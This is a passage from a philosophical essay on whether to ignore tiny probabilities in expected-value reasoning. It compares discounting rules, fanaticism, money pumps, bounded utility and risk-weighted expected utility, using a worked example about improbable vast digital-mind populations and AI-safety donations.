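Even eliminating this century's risk completely is worth only one century of human life, however high the risk was, because the risk cancels out of the calculation. On the same population assumptions, that is about 14 billion lives.

This is far from astronomical, but it can still favor AI safety. If the total risk is 1 in 6 per century, an absolute reduction of 10⁻¹⁰ (about 1 part in 1.7 billion of that risk) saves about eight lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 from bednets. Pandemic prevention saves about 0.002 lives, and asteroid detection far fewer.

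Constant risk would lower the chance of the largest digital populations much more, because they take so long to build. Even light takes about 1,000 centuries to cross the Milky Way. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving that long is around 10⁻⁷⁹, so Newberry's 10³⁴ minds would add almost nothing to the expected value. Kosonen replies that the risk may fall sharply once humanity gets through a few dangerous centuries. Thorstad thinks this is probably false. But constant risk seems the wrong assumption for a civilisation that has already settled many star systems, since few disasters could reach them all. If spreading out takes ten centuries with a 1 in 6 risk in each, the chance of surviving them is 16%, which is a small reduction compared with the other uncertainties in p.

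### Whether one person can make a difference

Even if the future is huge, one donation is very unlikely to decide whether it happens. According to the No Difference Argument, the donor should ignore a chance that small and buy bednets.

Tail Discounting doesn't support this argument. Extinction probably isn't in either tail, so a small change in its probability counts in full. In the worked example with Monton's threshold, even an act that raised p by 10⁻³⁰ would count, because p itself is above the threshold. An extra 10⁻³⁰ chance of 10³⁰ good lives would be worth one human life.

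Baseline State Discounting, the version of State Discounting that compares each option with doing nothing, fits the argument better. A donor using it can divide the future into three states: an AI catastrophe happens whatever the donor does, the donation prevents one, or no catastrophe happens whatever the donor does. The second state has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A donor who uses Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold ignores that state, so the donation ranks no higher than doing nothing, except perhaps when the ignored state is used to break ties. Bednets save lives in every state, so they rank above the donation.

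Kosonen objects that this way of dividing the future is arbitrary. AI catastrophes could happen in many ways, with different amounts of value at stake. If each way is treated as a separate state, the rule can exclude a person's chance of making a difference even when the total chance is high, because that chance is spread over many improbable states.

The rule can also prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse. In her example, humanity will last one billion years unless a space program extends that, and the threshold is just above 2%. The two programs cost the same and depend on chance events:

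| Event | Probability | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| B | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| C | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| D | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Program 1 does better than program 2 in event B and equally well in the others. But the rule groups events in which a program has the same result. Program 1 has a total probability of 2% of yielding five billion years, which is below the threshold, so the rule drops that result and values the program at 1.03 billion years. For program 2, the rule drops only event C and counts event B as part of a 4% chance of two billion years. This values program 2 at 1.04 billion years, so the rule picks it even though it is the worse program.

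Comparing the options directly with each other can also make preferences circular. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% and the rule ignores differences in risk smaller than two percentage points. One donation reduces the risk to 3%, a second reduces it to 4% and saves one life now, and bednets save two lives but leave the risk at 5%. The first donation beats bednets because a two-point difference counts. Bednets beat the second donation because the rule ignores a one-point difference and bednets save more lives. But the second donation beats the first, because the rule ignores the one-point difference between them and only the second saves a life now.

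It is also hard to decide what counts as one act. If risk reduction is proportional to spending, AI safety spending reaches Buffon's threshold at $10 billion. A single donor who gave that much would have a reason to give, but a million donors who gave $10,000 each would not, even though together they would reduce the risk by the same amount.

### Judging many people's acts together

Kosonen develops this into a general objection. Suppose an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and there are a million defence systems, each with a small cost to fire and an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of stopping it. If all of them fire, the chance of stopping the asteroid is 99.995%. But operators who use Buffon's threshold will each ignore their own chance and save the cost, and the asteroid will hit. The philosopher Derek Parfit called such situations Each-We Dilemmas, in which each person does better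 by the theory's standards but together they do worse. Voting has the same structure. One common argument for voting is that a vote has a tiny chance of deciding something that affects millions of people, and this argument fails if we ignore tiny chances.

She argues that to avoid such dilemmas, people who discount must consider whether everyone facing similar choices has a large enough chance of making a difference together. By her figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety reduces the risk by at least 1 in 100,000, so the No Difference Argument fails if we judge the donations together. If we shouldn't judge them together, discounting is implausible anyway, because it leads to the asteroid disaster. A reduction of 1 in 100,000 is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. If the risk from AI were 5% instead of 0.1%, the reduction would be 1 in 2,000, which is above both.

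A reader commenting on *Summary* objects that people who care only about welfare have no reason to consider this collective probability, because they can choose only their own actions, not everyone else's. Kosonen mentions several possible answers. Under rule-consequentialism, people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them, and firing at the asteroid would be such a rule. Under evidential decision theory, your choice is evidence about what similar people will choose, which could also justify firing. The commenter doubts that rule-consequentialism gives someone who can't control others a reason to act, and that evidential decision theory makes enough difference unless there are similar agents across a vast multiverse.

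It is also hard to say whose choices should be considered together. If we include only people alive now, the same dilemma can arise between us and future generations. If we include every agent anywhere, there may be so many that we hardly ever ignore small probabilities, and what we should do could depend on the choices facing aliens in another galaxy. These problems seem less serious than letting the asteroid hit.

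Judging acts together doesn't help when everyone's success depends on the same improbable fact. Kosonen points out that if an enormous number of people paid Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them would get the reward would be no higher than for one person, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. Suppose a million people work to ensure that the 10³⁰ digital minds have good lives. Together they might be almost certain to succeed if the population exists, but the chance that it will exist is still one in a trillion, which Buffon's threshold treats as zero for the whole group as well as for each member. If the population were likely to exist and each worker had a small independent chance of improving how people treat it, none of them should ignore that chance.

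## Objections to ignoring small probabilities, and replies

Buffon's threshold lowers the expected total in the worked example from about 10¹⁸ human-life-equivalents to 10¹⁴. Anyone who prefers the smaller figure has to show that the rule behind it is a reasonable way to rank prospects. Every version of the rule has consequences that are hard to accept, but so does fanaticism.

### A chain of good trades

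Beckstead and Thomas begin with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, and then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the ticket works with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and the person dies that night.

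If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then the last ticket is better than a certain year of life. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory that accepts this reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. The alternatives are to give up transitivity or to accept timidity, the view that at some point in the chain no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options deeply unpalatable. Tomi Francis's *Summary* of their paper points out that timidity is harder to defend when the tickets save other people's lives, because saving ten times as many people is plausibly ten times as good, while living ten times as long may not be ten times as good for one person.

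The same chain works with digital minds. Suppose a planner can create a trillion happy digital minds for certain, and each trade multiplies the number by ten and lowers the chance by 0.1% of its current value. Someone who uses Buffon's threshold accepts the first 9,205 trades. The next one would take the chance from just above 1 in 10,000 to just below it, so they refuse, even if it would multiply the population by a googol. Tail Discounting stops at the same trade. By then the planner has exchanged a certain trillion minds for a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10⁹²¹⁷ minds, which many people would call reckless.

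A defender of timidity could say that when a payoff is already enormous, even a slight drop in its probability is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Raising the prize to 10,000 lives looks like a great improvement, even if the winning mechanism now fails 1% of the time and saves only 999. The next change raises the prize to 100,000 lives, or 998 if the mechanism fails. After 1,000 such changes, each making the prize ten times larger at the risk of one life, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and a failure saves nobody.

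Discounting rules do badly in a version of this raffle set close to the threshold. If the chance of winning is 0.0001005 and we use Buffon's threshold, both Naive and Tail Discounting count the first change as a loss. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a vague threshold might help, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. That would make the cut-off less arbitrary, but anyone following the rule would still have to turn down excellent trades somewhere in the vague region.

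The chain is less persuasive as a reason to keep the digital term in the worked example. Moving from a certain 10¹⁴ human-life-equivalents to a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁰, in steps that each lower the chance by 0.1%, takes about 27,600 steps, and each step raises the payoff by only about 0.13%. Refusing these trades doesn't require timidity. A mildly risk-averse person would refuse them all but might still accept a tenfold gain for the same drop in probability.

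A large enough offer can overcome most caution. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, a forum post with a similar chain of offers, the lifespans grow so fast that even someone who values only the logarithm of a lifespan gains enormously. But physical estimates of the digital population stop at around 10⁵⁸ lives, so they don't support offers that grow without limit.

### When a better outcome counts for less

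Statewise Dominance is the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world, and better if it also turns out better in some state. Naive Discounting violates this principle. In Kosonen's example, one ticket pays $1,000,000 in a state with a probability below the threshold and another never pays anything, yet the rule ranks them equally.

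In the worked example, someone who follows Naive Discounting with Buffon's threshold would see no benefit in a free measure to ensure that the 10³⁰ digital minds, if they ever exist, have good lives. Barrington points out that people who exclude improbable states also become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. At Buffon's threshold, they would see no value in reducing the chance of 10³⁰ terrible lives from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in a trillion.

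Lexical Discounting gets these cases right because it breaks ties by ordinary expected value. Kosonen shows that it fails in a different case, where the threshold is 3% and the two tickets differ only in state 2.

| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $10 | $10 | $100 | nothing |
| Ticket B | $10 | $100 | $100 | nothing |

Ticket B is never worse than ticket A and pays $90 more in state 2. For both tickets, the chance of $100 is below the threshold, so the rule drops that prize and rescales the remaining probabilities. Ticket A has a 50% chance of $10, so it is worth 0.50 × $10 / 0.99, or about $5.05. Ticket B has a 49% chance of $10, so it is worth 0.49 × $10 / 0.98, or $5. The rule therefore ranks the worse ticket higher, with no tie to break. This happens because raising the prize in state 2 to $100 makes the rule ignore that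 state.

Digital populations can make the error much larger. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that 10²⁰ happy digital minds will exist, with that chance split equally between two states. With Buffon's threshold, the rule counts these minds, and the digital term is 10¹⁶. Now suppose someone can increase the population to 10³⁰ in one of the two states. Each population size then has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the rule ignores both, and the digital term falls to zero.

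Monton proposes adding dominance to the discounting rule as a separate principle. Beckstead and Thomas reply that this doesn't help when one option almost dominates another. If ticket B paid $9.99 instead of $10 in state 1, it would no longer dominate ticket A, and following the rule would again mean choosing ticket A. Monton also argues that violating dominance shouldn't count against discounting, because expected utility theory violates it too. Kosonen agrees that expected utility theory violates either dominance or another of its own axioms, but only in cases involving possible states with a probability of exactly zero. Ignoring a 1-in-20,000 chance seems a much more serious mistake.

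Tail Discounting avoids the problem by valuing both of the original tickets at about $5.11 and then using the removed tails to break the tie in favour of ticket B. So the dominance objection is a good reason to reject Naive and Lexical Discounting, but it doesn't restore the digital term in the worked example, because Tail Discounting with Buffon's threshold also removes that term.

### Repeated risks

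The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that people can't rationally neglect small probabilities, because the same small risk may come up repeatedly. Suppose a company runs 10³⁰ happy digital minds, and each day it can save a little money by skipping a check. Each skipped check has a 1-in-20,000 chance of making all their lives miserable from then on. If the company ignores risks below Buffon's threshold, it will skip the check every day, and the chance of disaster over a century will be about 84%.

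Kosonen reports that Smith and Monton reply that people should judge relevantly similar choices together. The company should see itself as choosing a policy for the century, and no one would ignore an 84% chance. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives the example of driving. The chance of dying on a single 500-mile drive is tiny, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. On this view, wearing a seatbelt for one drive is part of a general commitment to reducing the larger risk.

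Sensible people treat everyday risks this way. But the approach requires a way to decide which choices are similar enough to group, and it has an odd consequence near the end of a series. Suppose the company has skipped the check for a century without a disaster. The earlier risks are over, and the risk on the final day is still only 1 in 20,000. The policy still requires the check, even though that day's risk alone is small enough to ignore under the company's threshold.

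In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues directly for maximizing expected value, on the grounds that over a large enough series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected moral value. This is a good argument when the gains and losses are likely to even out, but someone who took a million independent one-in-a-trillion gambles would still have only a one-in-a-million chance of ever winning.

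The worked example doesn't involve a series of gambles, and p is still one in a trillion when we judge everyone's efforts together. So Isaacs's objection shows that a threshold is dangerous for people managing digital minds that already exist, but it gives much less reason to include an improbable population in the sum.

### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that leaves them with a sure loss. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that a pattern of preferences is irrational. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, another forum post, describes someone who pays a penny at 11:59 to swap option A for option B and another penny at 12:01 to swap back. Kosonen examines two money pumps that could be used against discounting small probabilities, each based on a standard axiom of expected utility theory.

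The Continuity axiom applies when X is better than Y and Y is better than Z. It requires that some gamble between X and Z, with a high enough chance of X, is better than Y, and that another, with a low enough chance of X, is worse than Y. Naive Discounting violates this because a prospect can lose all its value when its probability drops slightly below the threshold.

Suppose someone who ignores probabilities below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 has a chance of 10³⁰ good digital lives, but the probability is 10⁻²⁰ below the threshold, so they value it at nothing. A trader offers a guaranteed 10²⁰ digital lives in exchange, and they accept. The trader then offers to replace these with a chance of exactly 1 in 10,000 of 10³⁰ lives if they also give up 10¹⁴ human-life-equivalents, which is the whole biological term. Under the rule, the new chance is worth 10²⁶, so they accept again. They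 have given up all biological welfare to raise the original probability by 10⁻²⁰, which adds only 10¹⁰ lives in expectation.

The loss here is almost certain, but the slightly higher chance might make the difference. Tail Discounting also avoids this particular pump. It gives no value to a chance of exactly 1 in 10,000, and even above the threshold it would value an extra 10⁻²⁰ of probability at only about 10¹⁰ lives, so someone using it would refuse to pay the fee.

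But Tail Discounting does violate Independence, the axiom under which mixing two options with the same chance of a third never changes which is better. Let X be a 1% chance of 10³⁰ good digital lives and Y a guaranteed 10²⁰. With Buffon's threshold, X is better. Now suppose that each option is available only if a 1-in-1,000 event occurs. X then has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing its lives, which is below the threshold, while Y has a 1-in-1,000 chance, which is above it, so Y is now better.

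A trader can exploit this reversal as follows:

1. The person starts with X if the event occurs. They pay a small fee to exchange it for Y if the event occurs.
2. If the event occurs, Y is guaranteed and X has a 1% chance of paying off, so they pay another small fee to swap Y for X.
3. If the event doesn't occur, they get nothing and have still lost the first fee.

Whatever happens, they would have done better by refusing every trade. A person who thinks ahead would foresee this and refuse the first one, but the trader can change the arrangement. This time the person will have a free choice between X and Y if the event occurs. They know they would choose X then, but they now prefer Y, so they pay a fee to commit to Y in advance. They could have had the same prospect for free by waiting and choosing Y.

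Kosonen considers several policies that might prevent the loss. Myopic choice, which means judging each trade without looking ahead, leaves the person open to the first series of trades. Resolute choice means making a plan and sticking to it. The person would wait, decline to pay, and later choose Y. This prevents the loss, but it requires them to choose Y when their own rule ranks X higher. Self-regulation means avoiding series of choices that one can foresee will end badly. The person could then refuse to pay the fee, but unless they also resist choosing X later, they end up with the prospect they ranked lowest at the start.

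*Why you must maximize expected utility* raises a cruder escape, which is to violate an axiom only when nobody can exploit the violation. But a discounting rule can reverse its ranking even without a trader to exploit it. The chance of a vast digital population might be 1 in 100,000 because it depends on a scientific discovery that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring and would raise the population's chance to 1%. Someone with Buffon's threshold would spend nothing now to prepare for that population, even though they know they would pay an enormous amount for the same preparations after the discovery.

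Kosonen considers the Independence money pump the harder problem. The more plausible versions of discounting avoid the dominance violations but still violate Independence. Smith and Monton's reply to Isaacs doesn't apply here, because the pump doesn't rely on many similar small risks that someone could group together.

The money pumps are a serious objection to discounting, but defenders of the basic sum can't simply appeal to the axioms behind them. Kosonen notes that standard versions of these axioms imply that utility has an upper limit, whereas under totalism each additional happy life adds as much value as the last. The axioms therefore don't support counting 10³⁰ lives at full value.

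### Choosing what to ignore

In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel argues that these difficulties are unavoidable, because a discounter needs a precise procedure for choosing which improbable outcomes to ignore, and any such procedure leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences.

Tail Discounting can give fanatical verdicts when there are several possible populations. Suppose someone can give up the entire biological term of 10¹⁴ for a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁰ good digital lives. With Buffon's threshold, that chance falls in the ignored tail, so they refuse. Now suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that 10³¹ good digital lives will exist in another galaxy whatever anyone does, and that the two populations can't both exist. The larger population takes up the whole upper tail, so the gamble counts in full, at 10¹⁸ expected lives. Under the rule, the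 person should now accept it, even though the chance of success is still one in a trillion.

Procedures that compare options two at a time can make preferences circular, as in the earlier case of the three donations. Kosonen also describes a random number from 1 to 100 and three prospects:

- A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, and otherwise nothing.
- B always pays $10.
- C pays $1,000 on a 1, and otherwise $1.

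The rule groups numbers together when the difference between them doesn't affect the comparison, and it ignores any group with a probability below 2%. A beats B, because the numbers 1 and 2 form a group with a probability of exactly 2%, so the rule counts that group and A is worth $20. B beats C, because the rule ignores the 1% chance of a 1. But C beats A, because they pay the same on a 1 and different amounts on a 2. The two numbers therefore form separate groups, the rule ignores both, and C's $1 is better than nothing. Someone with these preferences would keep paying to swap one prospect for another.

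B is the best option when all three are compared at once. But if C is then withdrawn, A becomes better than B, although nothing about A or B has changed. Cibinel argues that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't solve the problem either, because it brings back one side of the dilemma or the other. He concludes that without a general framework to justify discounting, we must either accept the drawbacks of fanaticism or question whether a theory of how people ought to decide is possible.

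That is probably too pessimistic for a case as simple as the worked example, which has only two outcomes. Tail Discounting gives a clear, non-circular answer there. But realistic forecasts include many population sizes, and whether the rule ignores an improbable population can depend on how likely a larger one is.

### Lives that nobody can affect

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every timid theory makes decisions depend strangely on remote parts of the universe. A numerical case shows how this affects discounting. With Buffon's threshold, suppose a choice here creates either

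- 10³⁰ happy digital minds with a probability of 0.00009, or
- 10²⁰ happy digital minds with a probability of 0.00002, under different conditions.

The first option has the larger payoff and the higher probability. If the rest of the universe is empty, the rule ignores both chances and breaks the tie in favour of the first option. Now suppose that a distant galaxy, which nobody here can affect, will contain 10²⁰ happy minds in exactly the conditions in which the first option would succeed. If the planner picks the second option, the total probability that 10²⁰ minds exist somewhere is 0.00011, which is above the threshold. If they pick the first, the probability of slightly more than 10³⁰ minds is 0.00009, which is below it. The rule therefore favours the second option.

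Wilkinson, developing an objection from Derek Parfit, argues that if we reject fanaticism, how we should choose today can depend on how good life was for the ancient Egyptians. Someone deciding how to give to charity might then need to study Egyptology first. Wilkinson regards this as one of the most serious costs of rejecting fanaticism. His own Indology Objection adds that the person may know in advance which option the research would lead them to choose. They would prefer the safe option whatever they learned about past lives in India, yet while they are still uncertain they have to rank the long shot higher.

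Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither argument persuasive. The first depends on Separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected lives to two options never changes which is better. Russell shows that Separability conflicts with Stochastic Dominance, which is at least as plausible. Stochastic Dominance says that one prospect is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level.

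The proof uses the St Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes. Lottery W creates 2, 4, 8 and so on lives, depending on when a coin first lands heads. Lotteries X and Y each have the same probabilities as W but create one life fewer (1, 3, 7 and so on). Stochastic Dominance implies that W is better than either. Separability then implies that having W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there.

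Russell then links the lotteries with one extra coin toss. If the extra coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. This leaves the probabilities for X and Y unchanged, but together they now create twice as many lives as W in every case. So two copies of W would have to be better than X and Y together, even though both pairs always create the same number of lives.

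The Indology Objection relies on another general principle, about ranking options as one would after learning more. Russell shows that this principle, in its general form, also conflicts with fanaticism. But arguments for fanaticism still work with restricted versions of both this principle and separability. For example, separability can be limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which excludes the St Petersburg game. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true and that all the remaining consistent views are "very strange".

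The restricted principle applies to the worked example, which has only two outcomes, so the choice between 10³⁰ and 10²⁰ minds remains a problem for discounters. It is hard to see why people in another galaxy should affect which of these options is better. But discounters can reply that, by the lottery proof, fanatics' verdicts can't be entirely independent of distant lives either.

### The case for a threshold

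Monton's main argument is that in the St Petersburg game and Pascal's Mugging, expected-utility maximizers give up nearly everything they have for a remote chance of an enormous prize, so they very likely end up needlessly poor or close to death.

Kosonen takes this to an extreme in a dialogue called "Pascal's Hell". Satan offers to toss a coin. If it lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, but the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then he will return with the same offer, about 20 million times in all. Pascal accepts every offer, and everyone suffers for a billion years. Kosonen uses the story against the long-run defence of expected value, because refusing Satan is overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy over the whole series.

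The same is true in the worked example if someone can give up the biological welfare for a chance at the digital welfare. The sacrifice has a 99.9999999999% chance of achieving nothing. The basic sum only measures expected welfare, so it doesn't require a sacrifice, but people who use it to guide spending will face smaller versions of this choice.

Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. If people often fail to take small chances into account, their feeling that a small chance doesn't matter is weak evidence that it doesn't. But people who treat 1 in 100 and 1 in a million alike may also misjudge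 whether each trade in the devil's chain is worth making.

Smith defends discounting without relying on such intuitions. He argues that practical rationality can't require infinite precision. A carpenter asked for a one-metre shelf has done the job if the length is correct to within some tolerance. Similarly, a person can decide rationally without considering every outcome, however improbable. This argument supports having some threshold but doesn't determine how high it should be. Wilkinson adds that, on Smith's preferred reading, a gamble with finitely many outcomes always has a threshold below its least probable outcome. Smith's rule then limits the St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many possible prizes, but removes nothing from the worked example, so the digital term stays at 10¹⁸.

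*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) also resists the recent arguments for fanaticism, on the grounds that common sense requires a more moderate view.

### The price of fanaticism

Fanaticism also violates a dominance principle discussed by Beckstead and Thomas, which says that a prospect is better than another if it is better than every outcome the other could have. An expected-value maximizer values the St Petersburg game above any finite prize, so whatever they won in one game, they would swap it for a fresh game. The principle then implies that the fresh game is better than the first one was before it was played, but it isn't. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory must give up either this principle or an even more plausible one. The timid theories they discuss, including Tail Discounting, can keep both.

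Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity. A reckless person would exchange any finite payoff for any chance above zero, however tiny, of some much larger finite one. An infinite payoff is better still, so they would also exchange any finite payoff for the same chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that correctly believes, with near certainty, that infinite value is impossible. It can build a utopia or keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If its members are obsessed with infinity, they may spend nearly everything on the search and never stop, because they never become completely certain that it will fail.

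The possibility of infinite value is awkward for the basic sum. Any chance of infinitely many good lives makes the expected total infinite, and neither 10¹⁸ nor 10¹⁴ then affects it. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that our practical decisions might not change much, because a flourishing civilisation would be in the best position to achieve infinite value if anyone could. But the reasons for those decisions would be very odd. The main reason to prevent climate change might be that doing so slightly increases the chance of infinite value, and the harm to future generations would be a minor consideration.

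If people who are unsure which of these theories is right treat that uncertainty like any other and maximize expected utility across the theories, even a small credence in a reckless theory can make their overall preferences reckless. Beckstead and Thomas prove this for theories that each maximize expected utility, using the fact that a weighted sum of utility functions has no upper limit if any one of them has none. The proof doesn't directly cover discounting rules, which don't maximize expected utility, but simply averaging the theories by credence has a similar effect. Someone who is 99% confident in Buffon's threshold and 1% confident in the basic sum would give the digital term a weight of 10¹⁶, still 100 times the biological term.

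Beckstead and Thomas regard this as a possible objection to handling moral uncertainty that way. A person could instead follow the theory they find most credible. Someone who is 99% confident in Buffon's threshold would then ignore the digital minds completely.

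## Bounded value, risk aversion and stochastic dominance

People who find the digital term too large can, without ignoring any probability, cap the value of an outcome, give unlikely gains less weight than expected value does, or stop maximizing expected value and rule out only clearly inferior options. In the worked example, each approach can let someone choose the organisms' welfare over a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁰ digital minds. But each can also give the same answer as the basic sum if there is enough welfare elsewhere in the universe.

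### A ceiling on value

A simple function with a ceiling is

u(x) = x / (x + k)

where x is total welfare and k is the amount of welfare that gets halfway to the ceiling of 1. Welfare of 9k gets 90% of the way, and 99k gets 99%. The biological term is now the utility of a world with only the organisms. The digital term is p times the extra utility that the digital minds would bring.

Suppose k is 10¹⁴, the total welfare of the organisms. Their utility is then 0.5. Adding 10³⁰ happy minds raises it almost to 1, so the digital term is 10⁻¹² × 0.5, a trillionth of the biological term. If k is 10⁴⁰ instead, the organisms have a utility of 10⁻²⁶ and the minds raise it to 10⁻¹⁰. The digital term is then 10⁻²², which is 10,000 times the biological term, as in the basic sum.

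The table gives the digital term divided by the biological term for different populations, with p fixed at one in a trillion.

| Digital minds | No ceiling | k = 10¹⁴ | k = 10⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁴ |
| 10⁴⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 10⁵⁸ | 10³² | 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁴ |

If k is 10¹⁴, the first 10¹⁶ minds provide 98% of the maximum possible utility, so further minds add little. If k is 10⁴⁰, utility rises almost in proportion to the number of minds until the population gets close to 10⁴⁰.

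No number of digital minds can make the digital term exceed the biological one unless the ceiling k is above 10²⁶, which is the biological term of the basic sum divided by p. Any particular k is hard to justify, so a ceiling has much the same problem as a threshold. Kosonen notes that a very high ceiling technically avoids fanaticism but can still lead to the choices that made fanaticism objectionable.

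For totals below zero, we can use x / (|x| + k), which never falls below −1. With k at 10¹⁴, 10³⁰ miserable minds would lower utility from 0.5 to almost −1, a loss three times as large as the gain from as many happy ones. But if the organisms' lives are bad, as the earlier estimates suggest, utility starts at −0.5 and the gain is three times the loss. So whether nematodes have good or bad lives could determine whether we should care more about creating good digital lives or preventing bad ones.

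### Why existing lives change the worth of new ones

If the world already contains x units of welfare, one more happy life adds k/(x + k)² to utility. When x = k, that is a quarter of what the same life would add to an empty world, and when x = 99k, it is a ten-thousandth. So a person who thinks value is bounded can't judge the worth of new minds without knowing how much welfare already exists.

This has an awkward result when the existing total is very large. Suppose distant galaxies contain 10⁴⁰ human-life-equivalents of welfare whatever happens on Earth, and k is still 10¹⁴. Utility is already so close to the ceiling that nothing we do changes it much. But the small part of the curve that we can affect is almost straight, so changes in utility are nearly proportional to changes in welfare, and the digital term is again about 10,000 times the biological one.

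In this example, the ceiling protects the organisms only if welfare elsewhere is below about 10²⁶. Someone who wants a ceiling could count only welfare that their choices can affect, but would then need to explain why a life's value depends on who is choosing.

### Better for no one and worse for some

Kosonen shows that combining a ceiling with totalism can lead us to prefer a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some. In her simplest case, a gamble has an even chance of raising or lowering Alice's welfare, and the possible gain is slightly larger than the possible loss. The gamble affects nobody else, and it is good for Alice if higher expected welfare is better for her. But because the value curve flattens, the gain can count for less than the loss, in which case the theory ranks the gamble below leaving things as they are.

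One might reply that risk is bad for Alice too, so her own good should follow the same curve. Kosonen answers by making the gamble good for Alice even by that standard, then adding many other people whom it can't affect. They have very good lives if Alice wins and neutral lives if she loses. Her gain therefore adds almost nothing, because it comes in a world near the upper bound on value, while her loss comes in a world where it subtracts a lot.

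The other people could be digital minds. Suppose there is an even chance that 10³⁰ happy digital minds exist. A policy would give each of a thousand people two more happy years if the minds exist and take away one if they don't. Each person's expected gain is half a happy year. But with k at 10¹⁴, a happy year counts about 10³¹ times as much in the world without the minds, so the policy is worse than doing nothing according to the theory.

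Kosonen adds that a ceiling on value sometimes makes a chance of a headache outweigh an equal chance of a vast number of extra happy lives. In the same example, doubling the digital population in the world where it exists is worth only a fiftieth of one human life in the world where it doesn't.

This is a serious problem for anyone who adopted totalism because it promotes each person's good. But this is no reason to prefer a threshold, because discounting rules can also reject what is better for everyone, as in the celebratory gunfire case.

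### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, leaves the value of outcomes alone and changes how much their probabilities count. Order the outcomes from worst to best, with values v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on. Start with the worst, which one is sure to reach, then add each improvement weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much:

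REU = v₁ + r(P₂) × (v₂ − v₁) + r(P₃) × (v₃ − v₂) + …

P₂ is the chance of getting at least v₂, P₃ of getting at least v₃, and so on. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person might use r(p) = p², which makes an even chance of 100 units or nothing worth 25 units instead of 50.

In the worked example, the worst outcome is 10¹⁴, and the chance of improving on it by 10³⁰ is one in a trillion. With r(p) = p², the result is

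10¹⁴ + (10⁻¹²)² × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁴ + 10⁶

The digital term falls from 10¹⁸ lives to a million, which is a hundred-millionth of the biological term. The break-even probability rises from 10⁻¹⁶ to its square root, 10⁻⁸.

A larger population can still reverse this. If p is one in a trillion, more than 10³⁸ minds are enough, and Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives would give a digital term of 10³⁴. As Kosonen points out, risk weighting doesn't avoid fanaticism unless utility is also bounded.

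In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Buchak applies the theory to donations, including a choice between a health programme that will probably do some good and work that further reduces an already small chance of nuclear annihilation. The theory allows both r(p) = p and r(p) = p² as attitudes to risk, so it doesn't settle the choice by itself. Zhao, who favours maximizing expected value, grants that the usual arguments for doing so don't support it over risk-averse alternatives. It is also unclear whose attitude should determine r when the choice affects which people and digital minds will exist.

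### When the digital minds would suffer

Aversion to risk has the opposite effect if the digital lives would be bad. The worst outcome is now 10¹⁴ − 10³⁰, and the chance of avoiding it is 1 − 10⁻¹². With r(p) = p², the digital term is

−10³⁰ × [1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)²] ≈ −2 × 10¹⁸

The risk aversion that makes a chance of 10³⁰ happy lives worth only a million lives also makes an equal chance of 10³⁰ miserable lives count twice as much as it does in the basic expected value sum.

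Suppose instead that the one-in-a-trillion chance splits 51% to 49% between good and bad lives. The basic sum gives a digital term of 2 × 10¹⁶. With r(p) = p², that term becomes about −10¹⁸, because the bad possibility gets almost double weight and the good one almost none. If the bad population had a one-in-a-trillion chance, the good one would need a chance of at least 1.4 in a million to offset it.

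Risk aversion is a poor reason to stop thinking about digital minds. It makes creating happy ones much less urgent, but it strengthens the case for making sure that any vast digital population that comes about doesn't suffer.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

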